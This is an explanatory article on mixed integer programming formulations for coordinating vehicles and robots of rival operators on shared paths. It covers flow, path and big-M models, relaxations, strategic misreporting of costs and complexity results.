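# Mixed integer programming for coordinating self-interested agents on shared paths

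## What is being planned, and where do the agents' own interests come in?

Mixed integer programming is a method of mathematical optimisation for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 if a robot enters a cell at a given moment and 0 if it does not. Engineers use it, among other things, to plan the movements of many vehicles at once, so that each gets from its start to its goal through a shared space without colliding with the others. Much of this work assumes a single owner who can order any vehicle to wait for the good of the whole fleet. When the vehicles have different owners, who each care only about their own delays, a good joint plan works only if the owners are also willing to follow it.

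Robots from several logistics firms may share one warehouse floor, where a robot stopped in an aisle delays the other firms' robots. Parcel drones from competing operators need the same city airspace, and *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a projection of tens of thousands of simultaneous flight paths from urban parcel delivery alone. Trains from rival companies share tracks and junctions. Researchers call each vehicle an agent, but the interests belong to its operator.

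### Paths, time steps and collisions

The standard model is multi-agent path finding (MAPF). Research groups had been using slightly different versions of it, often without spelling them out, until Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) set out the definitions together in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*. The map is a graph whose vertices are places and whose edges connect places that a vehicle can move between directly. Each agent has a start vertex and a goal vertex. Time runs in equal steps, and at each step an agent either waits or moves to a neighbouring vertex. A path is a sequence of these actions that takes one agent from its start to its goal, and a solution is a set of paths, one for each agent, with no collisions.

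Modellers define collisions differently. Almost all work forbids vertex collisions, in which two agents occupy the same vertex at the same time. Most also forbids edge collisions, in which two agents swap places by crossing the same edge in opposite directions during one step. (Stern and colleagues call these swapping conflicts.) There is less agreement on whether to allow following, in which one agent enters a vertex during the same step as another leaves it. Search algorithms mostly permit it, while some methods that translate the problem into another mathematical form do not. A modeller must also decide whether an agent that reaches its goal stays there as an obstacle or disappears, as a drone disappears from air traffic when it lands.

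The model is a simplification that makes solutions worse. *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2026) compares the best solutions under these rules with the best solutions when time is continuous and collisions depend on the vehicles' actual shapes. The freer model improved solutions by at least 5% on average on narrow maps and 17% on open ones, mostly because it permits more kinds of move, such as diagonals. Doubling the resolution of the grid recovered less than 3%. The advantage of the simple model is scale. According to the paper, exact algorithms now find optimal solutions for the low hundreds of agents, and approximate ones can handle thousands.

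The two common measures for ranking solutions are the makespan, the time at which the last agent arrives, and the sum of costs, which adds up every agent's travel time in steps. Both count a step of an urgent delivery the same as a step of an idle repositioning trip. Friedrich and colleagues instead give each agent *i* its own cost per step, *cᵢ*, and a value, *vᵢ*, for reaching its goal, so a path of length *L* leaves the agent with *vᵢ* − *cᵢL*. The cost per step is private if only the agent knows it. The agent's individual cost is *cᵢL*, and the social cost is the sum of the individual costs. If every agent travels, the plan with the lowest social cost also leaves the agents best off in total, because the values add up to the same amount in every plan. Setting every *cᵢ* to one gives the ordinary sum of costs.

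### Two agents at a junction

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has five cells in the shape of a plus sign. Agent 1 starts in the west cell and wants to reach the east cell. Agent 2 starts in the north cell and wants to reach the south cell. Each needs two steps if the other is not in the way, and both would enter the centre cell at time 1. The vertex rule forbids that, so one of them has to wait. One step of delay costs agent 1 three units and agent 2 one unit.

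If agent 2 waits, agent 1 is in the centre at time 1 and at its goal at time 2. Agent 2 enters the centre at time 2, just as agent 1 leaves it, and arrives at time 3. The total delay cost is 1. If agent 1 waits one step instead, the delay cost is 3. The cost of travel without delay is the same in both cases, so it can be left out of the comparison, and the best joint plan is for agent 2 to wait.

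Both orders take five time steps in total, with the last arrival at time 3. Only the agents' private costs make one order better than the other, and a planner may not know those costs.

The example relies on the convention that permits following. Without it, the waiting agent would lose two steps instead of one, and the totals would be 2 and 6. Real vehicles can follow like this if they are small enough. Combrink and colleagues calculate that round robots moving in step on a square grid, and passing through the junction at right angles to each other as these two do, can do so safely if their radius is at most √2/4, or about 0.35, of the distance between cells.

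### How a mixed integer program finds the best plan

Two agents at one junction don't need an algorithm, but fifty agents on a large map have too many possible orders and detours to check one at a time. A mixed integer program (MIP) is a way to search these options without checking each one. In the notation of *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026), the general form is to choose a list of numbers *x* that minimises a cost *cᵀx*, subject to linear constraints *Ax* ≤ *b* and lower and upper limits on each number, where some of the numbers must be whole. In path planning, the whole numbers are mostly 0 or 1. For example, one number is 1 if agent 1 enters the centre at time 1 and 0 if it does not. A constraint then requires the numbers for any one cell at any one time to add up to at most 1.

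The whole-number requirement makes such a program hard to solve. Dropping it leaves a linear program, called the LP relaxation, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large, but the solution may contain fractions. Suppose three agents each request a slot, and any two of the requests clash somewhere on the map. An agent that does not get its slot takes its own side route at an extra cost of one. The planner can grant only one request, so the true optimum is 2. The LP relaxation can grant half of each request, since the constraints allow each pair to add up to one, and the total cost is then 1.5.

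No vehicle can half-enter a cell, so this is not a plan anyone could carry out. It is useful all the same. Every real plan is among the options of the relaxation, so no real plan can cost less than 1.5. The difference between the two optima, here 0.5, is the integrality gap. (At the five-cell junction the gap is zero: the relaxation already lets agent 1 go first, at a cost of 1.)

Branch and bound uses such bounds to find an exact answer. As *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) describes it, the solver first solves the relaxation and stops if all the variables that must be whole numbers are whole. Otherwise, it picks one that is fractional and splits the problem in two, requiring that variable to be at most its value rounded down in one half and at least its value rounded up in the other. The split rules out the fractional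 answer but keeps the best feasible plan in at least one half. The solver then treats each half the same way.

With the three requests, the solver might split on agent 1. If agent 1 gets its slot, the other two cannot have theirs, and the cost is 2. This is a valid plan, so the solver keeps it. If agent 1 does not get its slot, the relaxation of the remaining problem also costs 2. No plan in that half can beat the first one, so the solver discards that half without searching further. Solving two small linear programs is therefore enough to find a plan and prove that no better one exists.

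In larger problems the solver tracks two figures, the cost of the best feasible plan found so far and the lowest bound among the cases still open. When the two are equal, the bound proves that the plan is optimal. Users often stop earlier. *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (2020) describes accepting the best plan so far once the gap between the two figures falls below a threshold that depends on the application. A weak relaxation leaves the bound low, so the solver can discard few cases, and the number of open cases may double with each split.

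### Planning one agent after another

Prioritised planning avoids the joint program by planning for one agent at a time. The algorithm in *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (Čáp, Novák and colleagues, 2014) ranks the agents, then goes down the ranking and gives each agent its best path around the fixed obstacles and the places and times already taken by higher-ranked agents. If an agent has no path left, the algorithm reports failure.

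At the junction, this takes two path searches, and the result depends on the ranking. The delay cost is 1 if agent 1 is ranked first and 3 if agent 2 is.

The method is fast because it never revises a decision, but this can also stop it from finding a solution. Čáp and colleagues give the example of two robots that must travel in opposite directions along a corridor barely wider than one of them. Whichever plans first takes a path that conflicts with every path open to the other, so both rankings fail. *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) shows that any ranking produces a solution if every agent can wait indefinitely at its start and at its goal without blocking anyone, which a warehouse can arrange. At worst, each agent waits at its start until all those ranked above it have arrived. Even then, the solution may not be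 the best one. In one of the paper's examples, the best joint plan takes 48 steps in total and no ranking gets below 49, because the best plan sends agent 1 ahead of agent 2 at one place and behind it at a later one, which a fixed ranking cannot do.

An agent benefits from a high rank, but the procedure does not check how the ranking was produced or whether the agents influenced it.

### Leaving the path, misreporting, refusing to take part

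Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Where Paths Collide*, point out that the usual formulations assume agents have no incentive to deviate from the central plan. That assumption suits agents run by a single organisation but is doubtful when they belong to separate stakeholders. In a lecture on the Nobel Prize website (2018), the economist Roger Myerson described how the theory of mechanisms, which studies the design of rules for self-interested participants, added incentive constraints to the familiar resource constraints. In path planning, the collision rules are resource constraints, and the incentive constraints a planner must add depend on what the agents are able to do.

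An agent may leave its assigned path even when the planner knows every start, goal and cost. *Multi-Agent Path Finding for Self Interested Agents* (Bnaya, Stern and colleagues, 2013) uses human drivers as its example. Its agents follow a path only if it has the lowest cost for themselves, and they plan as if no other agents were present. When two of them meet, one gets the right of way at random and the other replans around it. Real drivers do look at the traffic, and a more calculating agent would choose its path based on what it expects others to do. The planner may tell agent 2 to wait at the junction but cannot force it to. Whether agent 2 will wait depends on whether the plan is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own path alone.

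An agent may misreport its cost. Even a planner with full control of the movements, as a drone traffic authority might have, sees only the costs that operators declare. Friedrich and colleagues note that an agent may be tempted to exaggerate its cost of delay so that the algorithm favours it in a conflict. If agent 2 declares a delay cost of 4 instead of its true cost of 1, the program sends it through first and agent 1 waits. The solver's certificate of optimality is valid for the declared costs, under which this plan costs 3 and the alternative 4, but the true cost has risen from 1 to 3.

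How much an agent can hide varies from model to model. Friedrich and colleagues treat both the cost per step and the value of arrival as private. They assume agents report their starts and goals honestly, since a path to the wrong place is useless to the agent that asked for it. Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, keep only the cost per step private. Agents can also misreport outside grids. In some simulations in *Paying for Space* (2026), a study of collision avoidance among robots with continuous motion, one randomly chosen robot misstates its costs by a factor of 100. Designers mostly use payments to get honest reports. A mechanism is truthful, or strategyproof, if each agent does best by reporting its true cost, whatever the others report.

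Finally, even an honest agent that would follow any plan it accepts may refuse to take part if the plan on offer is worse than staying at home. Suppose each step of travel or delay costs agent 1 three units, and arrival is worth eight. Going first takes two steps and leaves a surplus of two. Going second takes three steps and costs nine, so the trip is not worth making. To foresee this, the planner needs to know the value of arrival as well as the cost of delay, and it usually has to rely on the operator for both. Any charge also reduces the agent's surplus. Friedrich and colleagues therefore require that no agent end up worse off than if it had not taken part, a condition known as individual rationality. In their model, an agent whose path would cost more than its arrival is worth does not move.

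They and Anand and colleagues state this condition separately from truthfulness, which does not guarantee it. A flat entry fee of a hundred units would leave every agent's best report unchanged, because the fee is the same whatever the agent reports, but no agent at this junction would take part.

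## How is the joint plan written as a mixed integer program?

To write a traffic problem as a mixed integer program, a modeller must first choose what each yes-or-no variable represents. It can represent one move by one agent at one moment, or an agent's entire path. For vehicles that move continuously, it usually indicates something about a pair of vehicles, such as which goes first. The resulting programs differ enormously in size, and also in how good a bound the LP relaxation gives.

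### One variable for each move

The flow model uses a time-expanded graph, which contains a copy of the map for every time step. Each edge leads from a cell in one copy to the same cell in the next copy if the agent waits, or to a neighbouring cell if it moves. A path through this graph specifies the agent's position at every time step, so waiting two steps and then crossing is also a path.

Yu and LaValle published a program of this kind in *Planning Optimal Paths for Multiple Robots on Graphs* (2013). They treat each robot as one unit of its own commodity, which flows through the time-expanded graph from the robot's start to its goal. Collision-free plans of at most *T* steps correspond one to one to the integer flows that deliver every robot.

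Let *xᵢ*(*u*, *v*, *t*) be 1 if agent *i* goes from cell *u* at time *t* to cell *v* at time *t* + 1, and 0 if it does not. When *u* and *v* are the same cell, the agent waits. Agent *i* starts at *sᵢ* and must be at its goal *gᵢ* at the horizon *T*. At time 0 the program includes only moves out of the agent's own start. The constraints are:

- Every agent leaves its start: Σᵥ *xᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *v*, 0) = 1.
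- Flow conservation, for each agent, each cell *v* and each time *t* from 1 to *T* − 1: Σᵤ *xᵢ*(*u*, *v*, *t* − 1) = Σᵤ *xᵢ*(*v*, *u*, *t*). An agent that enters a cell also leaves it, if only by waiting there.
- Every agent ends at its goal: Σᵤ *xᵢ*(*u*, *gᵢ*, *T* − 1) = 1.
- At most one agent per cell *v* and time *t*: Σᵢ Σᵤ *xᵢ*(*u*, *v*, *t* − 1) ≤ 1.
- No swaps, for each pair of neighbouring cells and each step: Σᵢ [*xᵢ*(*u*, *v*, *t*) + *xᵢ*(*v*, *u*, *t*)] ≤ 1.

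The objective takes more care. One might charge agent *i* its cost *cᵢ* for every step except waits at the goal. But an agent can reach its goal, wait there, step aside to let another pass and then return, and the free waits would hide part of its travel time. Yu and LaValle (2015), in *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, deal with this by adding a binary variable *yᵢ*(*t*), which can be 1 only if the agent is at its goal at time *t* and stays there to the end. Two inequalities do the work when the aim is to arrive early: *yᵢ*(*t*) ≤ Σᵤ *xᵢ*(*u*, *gᵢ*, *t* − 1) and *yᵢ*(*t*) ≤ *yᵢ*(*t* + 1). The agent's travel time is then *T* + 1 − Σₜ *yᵢ*(*t*), with *t* running from 1 to *T*. If the horizon is 3 and the agent arrives at time 2, two of the *y* variables are 1 and the travel time is 4 − 2 = 2. The social cost to minimise is

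Σᵢ *cᵢ* [*T* + 1 − Σₜ *yᵢ*(*t*)].

The program is easy to write down but very large. With 100 agents on an empty 32 by 32 grid and a horizon of 60 steps, each agent has five possible actions (wait, or move in one of four directions) in each of 1,024 cells at each step. This gives 30.7 million variables, or slightly fewer because border cells have fewer neighbours. Flow conservation takes about six million equations, while the collision rules add only 61,440 constraints on cells and 119,040 on swaps. A 60-step horizon is still too short for an agent to cross the grid from corner to corner, which takes 62 steps.

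Many of the variables can never be 1, so a modeller can delete them before the solver starts. At time 0 an agent has at most five moves, so nearly all of its 5,120 variables for that step can go. The modeller keeps a move only if the agent can reach the move's starting cell in time and still get to its goal by the horizon. This pruning removes fewer variables when an agent has more time to spare. An agent whose goal is ten steps away can wander 25 cells off its route and come back, while one whose goal is 58 steps away can barely stray. At the five-cell junction from the first section, with a horizon of 3, pruning leaves 14 of 78 variables.

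The modeller also has to choose the horizon. To minimise the makespan, the time at which the last agent arrives, Yu and LaValle start with the time the longest trip would take on an empty map and add one step at a time until the program has a solution. To minimise total distance, they show that a horizon of *n* times the smallest makespan is enough for *n* agents. For 100 agents and a makespan of 60, that means 6,000 steps and about three billion variables. A shorter horizon keeps the program manageable, but the solver then proves a plan optimal only among those that fit within it.

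Even so, general-purpose solvers do well on some crowded maps. In the 2013 experiments, Yu and LaValle filled a four-by-four grid with 16 robots, none of them at its goal, so the robots could move only by rotating around closed loops. The solver found a plan with the smallest makespan in all 100 random cases, taking 18.9 seconds on average, while a breadth-first search over joint positions ran out of memory within minutes. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) proposes an exact integer program for a similarly dense setting, an automated garage in which robots shuffle cars that block one another.

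For larger cases, Yu and LaValle split the time horizon into pieces, give each robot an intermediate goal for each piece, and solve the smaller programs separately. This gives near-optimal makespans for hundreds of robots, often in seconds. The method suits the makespan because the makespans of the pieces add up, but individual arrival times don't. For example, a robot that waits at its start through the first half and takes one step in the second has an arrival time of zero in the first piece, but in the joint plan it arrives after the halfway point. The method therefore fits poorly with agents that each count their own delay.

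### One variable for each path

The path model replaces the many small decisions with one large one. Lam, Le Bodic and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-and-Cut-and-Price for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, build their solver on it, as do Gerlach, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Multi-Agent Pathfinding*. Let *Pᵢ* be the set of all paths that take agent *i* from its start to its goal within the horizon, and let *λₚ* be 1 if the agent takes path *p*. With *Lₚ* for the number of steps in the path, the program is to minimise

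Σᵢ Σₚ *cᵢ Lₚ λₚ*, where *p* runs over *Pᵢ*,

subject to:

- Each agent takes exactly one path: the *λₚ* in *Pᵢ* add up to 1.
- For each cell and time, the *λₚ* of all paths that occupy the cell at that time add up to at most 1.
- For each pair of neighbouring cells and each step, the *λₚ* of all paths that cross between them in either direction add up to at most 1.
- Each *λₚ* is 0 or 1.

The program needs no conservation equations, because a path is continuous by definition. On the grid with 100 agents, one equation per agent replaces about six million conservation equations, which reduces the total number of constraints from more than six million to about 180,000. The program doesn't need the *y* variables either, because the modeller calculates each path's cost to its agent beforehand and enters it as a number. This cost doesn't have to be proportional to time. For example, the program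 can represent an operator that loses nothing from a delay of up to five steps but owes a large contractual penalty after that, without any new constraints.

The number of variables instead grows exponentially with the number of time steps, *T*. Gerlach and colleagues put it on the order of the number of agents times *Sᵀ*, where *S* is the average number of actions per cell. With five actions and 60 steps, *Sᵀ* is about 10⁴². Most of these sequences of moves run off the map or miss the goal, but far too many remain to list. Solvers therefore start with a few paths per agent and add others only when they could improve the plan, a technique called column generation.

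Lam and colleagues call the flow model an inefficient representation, though still reasonably effective on small problems. It is inefficient because of its size, since its relaxation is about as strong as the path model's. Every edge leads forward in time, so any fractional flow from an agent's start to its goal splits into fractional paths, and any mix of fractional paths adds up to a fractional flow. The two relaxations therefore give the same bound if the costs attach to moves. Lam and colleagues list a tighter relaxation among the general strengths of the method they use, but they claim only the other strengths for their own algorithm, which can hand the search for paths to a specialised routine and use both views of the problem when adding constraints.

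The junction is small enough to write out in full. With a horizon of 3, each agent has three paths. It can go directly (*dᵢ*), wait one step at its start (*wᵢ*), or enter the centre and wait there (*mᵢ*). Either kind of wait delays it by one step. With the same delay costs as before, three for agent 1 and one for agent 2, the program is to minimise

3(*w*₁ + *m*₁) + (*w*₂ + *m*₂)

subject to

- *d*₁ + *w*₁ + *m*₁ = 1 and *d*₂ + *w*₂ + *m*₂ = 1 (one path each),
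- *d*₁ + *m*₁ + *d*₂ + *m*₂ ≤ 1 (the centre at time 1),
- *w*₁ + *m*₁ + *w*₂ + *m*₂ ≤ 1 (the centre at time 2).

No other cell or edge can cause a conflict. Adding the two inequalities and subtracting the two equations gives *m*₁ + *m*₂ ≤ 0, so neither agent waits in the centre, even fractionally. The remaining constraints force *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, so there is one delay in total, which the solver places where it adds least to the objective. Even without a whole-number requirement, the solver sets *w*₂ = 1 and *d*₁ = 1, for an objective value of 1, so the integrality gap at this junction is zero.

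### Continuous motion: which side, and who goes first

A grid suits robots that stop in cells, but it suits a drone less well because momentum prevents the drone from turning on the spot. In *Multi-vehicle Cooperative Control Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Earl and D'Andrea plan for small wheeled robots whose positions, velocities and motor commands are all continuous variables. Time is still divided into steps, and the state at each step is a fixed linear function of the previous state and command, so the dynamics become linear constraints. A polygon approximates the circular limit on the commands, which makes that limit linear too. For one robot on an empty field, the result is a linear program with no integer variables.

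Whole numbers come in with the first obstacle. A robot may pass to the left or to the right of it, but the average of a position on the left and one on the right can lie inside it. Linear constraints always allow the average of two points that they allow, so they cannot rule out the obstacle while keeping both sides open. Earl and D'Andrea draw a polygon around the obstacle and require the robot to be beyond at least one of its sides. Each side *m* gets a binary variable *bₘ* and a constraint of the form

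distance in the direction of side *m* > *R* − *H bₘ*,

where *R* is the obstacle's radius and *H* is a large constant. If *bₘ* is 0, the robot must be beyond that side. If *bₘ* is 1, the right-hand side becomes so negative that the constraint holds anywhere on the field. A further constraint requires at least one *bₘ* to be 0. For this to work, *H* has to exceed the largest dimension of the field plus the radius of the obstacle. Modellers usually call such a constant *M*, and the technique big-M.

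The same method keeps two vehicles apart if the constraints refer to the difference between their positions. Ren, Philip and colleagues (2025) do this for rectangular vehicles in *CP-MILP*. Thirteen vehicles form 78 pairs, so with four sides and 100 time steps, the program needs 31,200 binary variables for separation between vehicles alone. The constraints apply only at the chosen times, so a path can clip an obstacle between two time steps, as Earl and D'Andrea show. They repair such plans by adding constraints at the moments of collision and solving again, which keeps the program smaller than a fine time grid would.

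If every vehicle already has a fixed route, the only question left is who goes first at each place where routes meet. Peng and Akella (2005), in *Coordinating Multiple Robots with Kinodynamic Constraints Along Specified Paths*, use one binary variable for each pair of robots and each zone where they could collide. At the junction, let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the times at which the agents enter the centre, neither earlier than 1, and let *δ* be 1 if agent 1 goes first. The program is to minimise 3(*t*₁ − 1) + (*t*₂ − 1) subject to

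- *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁ + 1 − *M*(1 − *δ*),
- *t*₁ ≥ *t*₂ + 1 − *Mδ*.

When *δ* = 1, the first line makes agent 2 enter at least one step after agent 1, and the large constant switches off the second line. When *δ* = 0, the second line applies instead and makes agent 1 enter at least one step after agent 2. This program has three variables, compared with six in the path model and 14 in the pruned flow model, and all three have an optimal value of 1.

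Its relaxation, however, gives a useless bound. With *M* = 100 and *δ* = ½, the two constraints require only that neither agent enter more than 49 steps before the other. Both can then enter at time 1 at a cost of 0, which is the cost if collisions are ignored. The relaxation of the path model gave the true cost of 1.

A smaller constant helps but does not prevent every overlap. If neither agent ever needs to enter after time 2, *M* = 2 is large enough, but *δ* = ½ still allows both to enter together. With *M* = 2 this happens only if *δ* is exactly one half, while with *M* = 100 any value from 0.01 to 0.99 allows it. In a larger program, where other constraints push the binary variables away from one half, the smaller constant rules out overlaps that the larger one allows. Very large constants also cause a numerical problem, because solvers commonly treat a value within 0.00001 of a whole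 number as whole. With *M* at a million, an error of that size loosens a constraint by ten time steps.

At the junction, the solver needs to branch only once, on *δ*, to get the right answer. In a busy scene it may have to branch on most pairs, because deciding who goes first in one pair leaves all the other pairs free to overlap in the relaxation. The *Operations Research* page in the documentation for Flatland, a train-traffic simulator, describes a solver that keeps every train on its shortest route and decides only the order of trains at each track cell. It found feasible plans for 999 of 1,000 competition scenarios, so alternative routes were almost never necessary, but its computing time rose exponentially with the number of trains.

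Ren and colleagues remove some of the large constants. In the older model, a binary variable marks the step at which a vehicle arrives, and big-M constraints tie its position to the goal at that step. Their program instead uses a variable *βₜ*, which is 1 while the vehicle is under way and can only change from 1 to 0. The new constraint limits the motor command to *uβₜ*, where *u* is its normal maximum. The vehicle cannot accelerate when *βₜ* = 0 and has half the normal command range when *βₜ* = ½, so the limit now applies to fractional solutions too. The method assumes that a vehicle can rest at its goal without a command.

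The two programs have the same optimum, and the new one is often faster. For vehicles that can change velocity instantly, it solved cases with up to 13 agents within five minutes, while the older one ran out of time with more than ten agents. For vehicles that control only their acceleration, the advantage mostly disappeared when the solver had to get within 5% of the optimum. Both programs still use large constants in the constraints that keep vehicles apart, which may explain why the gain is limited.

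*Paying for Space* keeps robots apart without binary variables. For each pair of robots and each time step, it places a dividing line between them, and a continuous variable between 0 and 1 sets how much space each robot gets. This guarantees the required distance and leaves a convex program that solvers handle quickly. However, the program covers only part of the collision-free space, so it can miss plans in which the robots pass each other differently.

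### Graphs of convex sets

A newer encoding combines the flow model with continuous motion. *Shortest Paths in Graphs of Convex Sets* (Marcucci, Umenberger and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph whose vertices are convex regions and whose edges join regions the vehicle can pass between. For a drone, the regions might be the pieces of free airspace between buildings. The program picks a path through the graph and, at the same time, a point in each region along it.

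The program has to multiply the decision to use an edge, *y*, by the position *x* at which the vehicle uses it, and products of variables are not linear. Marcucci and colleagues replace the product with a new variable, *z*, and scale the region by *y*. If the region consists of the points with *Ax* ≤ *b*, they require *Az* ≤ *by*. With *y* = 1, *z* is a point in the region, and with *y* = 0 (for a bounded region) it must be 0. If the region is the interval from 0 to 10 and *y* = ½, *z* lies between 0 and 5, whereas a big-M constraint can still allow the whole interval. The *y* and the *z* that flow into a region must equal those that flow out, so the vehicle leaves each region from the point where it arrived.

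If every region shrinks to a single point, the program becomes the ordinary flow model for one agent. Marcucci and colleagues find that the relaxation is usually very tight in their experiments, but they also construct a case in which it can be arbitrarily loose.

This works well for one vehicle, but extending it to many is harder. One approach treats the whole team as a single object, so that each point in a region gives the positions of all the vehicles. Ten drones in three dimensions then need regions in 30 dimensions, and the modeller has to build new regions whenever the team changes size. Tang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets*, avoid this by adding only time as a dimension and using prioritised planning. They plan one robot at a time, then remove the space and time it will occupy from the regions available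 to later robots. Since solving each of these programs directly can take a lot of computation, they search over sequences of regions instead. They coordinate up to 100 robots within a minute, but they no longer solve a joint program, and their guarantees for each single robot do not extend to the team. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Integer Conic Programming for Multi-Agent Motion Planning in Continuous Space*, keep the joint program and allow curved constraints, which can represent straight-line distance exactly. Ren, who worked on both that program and *CP-MILP*, reports with colleagues that such conic programs scale poorly and often run slower than linear ones.

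### Where the agents' own costs enter

In the flow and path models, an agent's interest is represented by the weight *cᵢ* on its travel time. Only the ratios between these weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves the best plan unchanged. An agent with a weight of zero can wait until the horizon, because its delay adds nothing to the total. The trajectory model of Ren and colleagues, in its basic form, cannot represent individual urgency, since one set of *βₜ* variables covers the whole team and measures only the last arrival. They also describe a variant with separate variables for each agent, which allows separate weights.

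Agents may care about more than time. *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives each car on a motorway a preferred speed, a preferred lane, and its own penalty weights for missing either, for accelerating and for changing lanes. Other cars affect a car's objective only indirectly, through safety rules that limit where it can drive. The cars then plan in turn, each responding to the current plans of the rest.

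Friedrich and colleagues include the value of arriving, *vᵢ*, and the path model can do the same with two changes. Each agent takes at most one path instead of exactly one, and the program maximises the sum of (*vᵢ* − *cᵢLₚ*)*λₚ*. An agent without a path stays off the map and gets zero. In the junction example, suppose arriving is worth 6.5 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2, and their costs per step are still three and one.

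| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes first, agent 2 waits | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Agent 2 goes first, agent 1 waits | −2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 goes, agent 1 stays at home | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 1 goes, agent 2 stays at home | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best plan keeps agent 1 at home. If agent 1 entered the centre before agent 2, its operator would gain 0.5 and agent 2's operator would lose 1. The program correctly selects the plan with the higher total, but agent 1's operator receives none of that total.

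Putting agents' interests into the objective gives no agent a reason to comply, because the solver sets all the variables at once, as if one person owned every vehicle, while each operator controls only its own. The constraints are about cells and times, and none of them compares the path an agent receives with the other paths it could take. Adding that comparison takes more than one extra constraint, because an agent's best alternative depends on what the others do, and finding it is itself an optimisation problem.

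A high weight *cᵢ* makes the solver less likely to delay agent *i*, but an agent that does have to wait receives no compensation, and an operator that exaggerates its weight pays nothing for doing so.

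## Which versions of the problem are easy and which are hard?

The integrality gap is zero at the junction and 0.5 in the example with three requests. For a few versions of the path-planning problem, the gap is always zero, so a linear-programming solver finds the best plan without branching. In these versions, any agent may go to any goal, and researchers call the agents anonymous or unlabelled. For example, a warehouse may need a robot at each of fifty stations, but it doesn't matter which robot goes where. For most other versions, theorists have proved results that make a fast exact method very unlikely.

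### Interchangeable agents and the earliest common finish

Suppose the planner in the anonymous problem wants the last agent to arrive as early as possible. It fixes a horizon *T* and sends one unit of flow into the time-expanded graph at each start. At most one unit may pass through a cell at any time, and flow may leave only from the goal cells at time *T*. A plan of at most *T* steps exists exactly when as many units can get through as there are agents. Finding the most flow that can get through is the maximum-flow problem, which has had fast algorithms for decades. Yu and LaValle solved the anonymous problem this way in 2013.

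When agents are interchangeable, the program needs only one set of flow variables instead of one per agent. On the 32 by 32 grid with 60 steps, that is about 307,000 variables, compared with 30.7 million for 100 agents with individual goals. The rule against swaps is also unnecessary, because two agents that would swap places can both wait, and each can then follow the rest of the other's path.

Agents that can finish within one horizon can also finish within a longer one by waiting at the end, so the planner can find the smallest feasible horizon by binary search. Khan and Durham (2026), in *Optimal and Scalable MAPF via Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges*, give an upper limit for the search of the number of agents plus the number of cells minus one. For 100 agents on 1,024 cells, the limit is 1,123 steps, so the search needs at most eleven linear programs.

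These linear programs have whole-number solutions because their constraint matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. A linear program with a bounded feasible region always has an optimal solution at a corner of that region, where enough constraints hold with equality to fix every variable. Cramer's rule gives each variable there as one determinant divided by another. Total unimodularity makes the denominator 1 or −1, and the numerator is a whole number if the right-hand sides of the constraints are whole numbers. Every corner is then a plan that doesn't split any agent.

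For a single flow, every square block of the constraint matrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Each move leaves one point in the time-expanded graph and enters another, so its column has one −1, one +1, and zeros elsewhere. To limit a cell to one agent, the modeller splits it into an entry and an exit joined by an edge, and the limit becomes an upper bound on one variable. If a square block has a column of zeros, its determinant is 0. If every column has both its entries, the rows add up to zero, so the determinant is also 0. Otherwise some column has a single non-zero entry, and the determinant equals that of a smaller block, apart from the sign, so the same argument applies to the smaller block.

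The three requests from the first section fail this test. Their pairwise conflicts give a matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which has determinant 2. Solving the constraints involves dividing by 2, which produces the half-granted slots.

Objective coefficients do not appear in the constraint matrix, so a planner can penalise the use of a busy cell at a busy time and still get whole paths. Khan and Durham warn that extra constraints typically destroy total unimodularity. Even adding a variable for the last arrival time, so that one program can minimise it directly, generally destroys this property, which is a reason to search over time horizons instead. In *Efficient Path Planning and Task Allocation Algorithm for Boolean Specifications*, Hustiu, Abolpour and colleagues (2025) prove total unimodularity for some cases of another model, in which identical robots must together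 occupy a required combination of regions. They plan for up to 500 robots with linear programs.

Versions that are easy in this sense still take time to solve. Khan and Durham tested square grids of 2,500 to 22,500 cells, with robots on 5% of the cells and a horizon of 30 steps. Solving time grew roughly as the number of cells to the power 1.68, so a map nine times as large took about 40 times as long.

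### Individual goals and rival fleets

An operator with a parcel for a particular address cannot accept another operator's destination, so each agent needs its own flow. The limit of one agent per cell then sums variables from different flows. This gives the column for passing through a cell a third non-zero entry, in the row for the shared limit, so the determinant argument no longer works.

Yu and LaValle proved in 2013 that when each agent has its own goal, it is NP-hard to minimise the makespan, the total arrival time, the total distance or the longest distance any agent travels. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Nobody has found one, and most researchers believe that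 none exists, so a cleverer formulation is unlikely to remove the difficulty. Social cost is at least as hard to minimise as total arrival time, which is the special case where every *cᵢ* is one.

Finding the best plan is the hard part. Methods that find some collision-free plan in polynomial time date back to 1984 (Edelkamp, 2025, *Solving Multi-Agent Multi-Goal Path Finding Problems in Polynomial Time*), but they do not optimize its length.

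The problem is hard even with only two rival fleets. Geft (2023), in *Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Multi-Agent Path Finding on 2D Grids*, considers two teams, each with its own set of goals, where any member of a team may serve any of that team's goals. An example is two logistics firms running identical robots on one warehouse floor. On a grid with obstacles, minimising either the makespan or the sum of costs is NP-hard.

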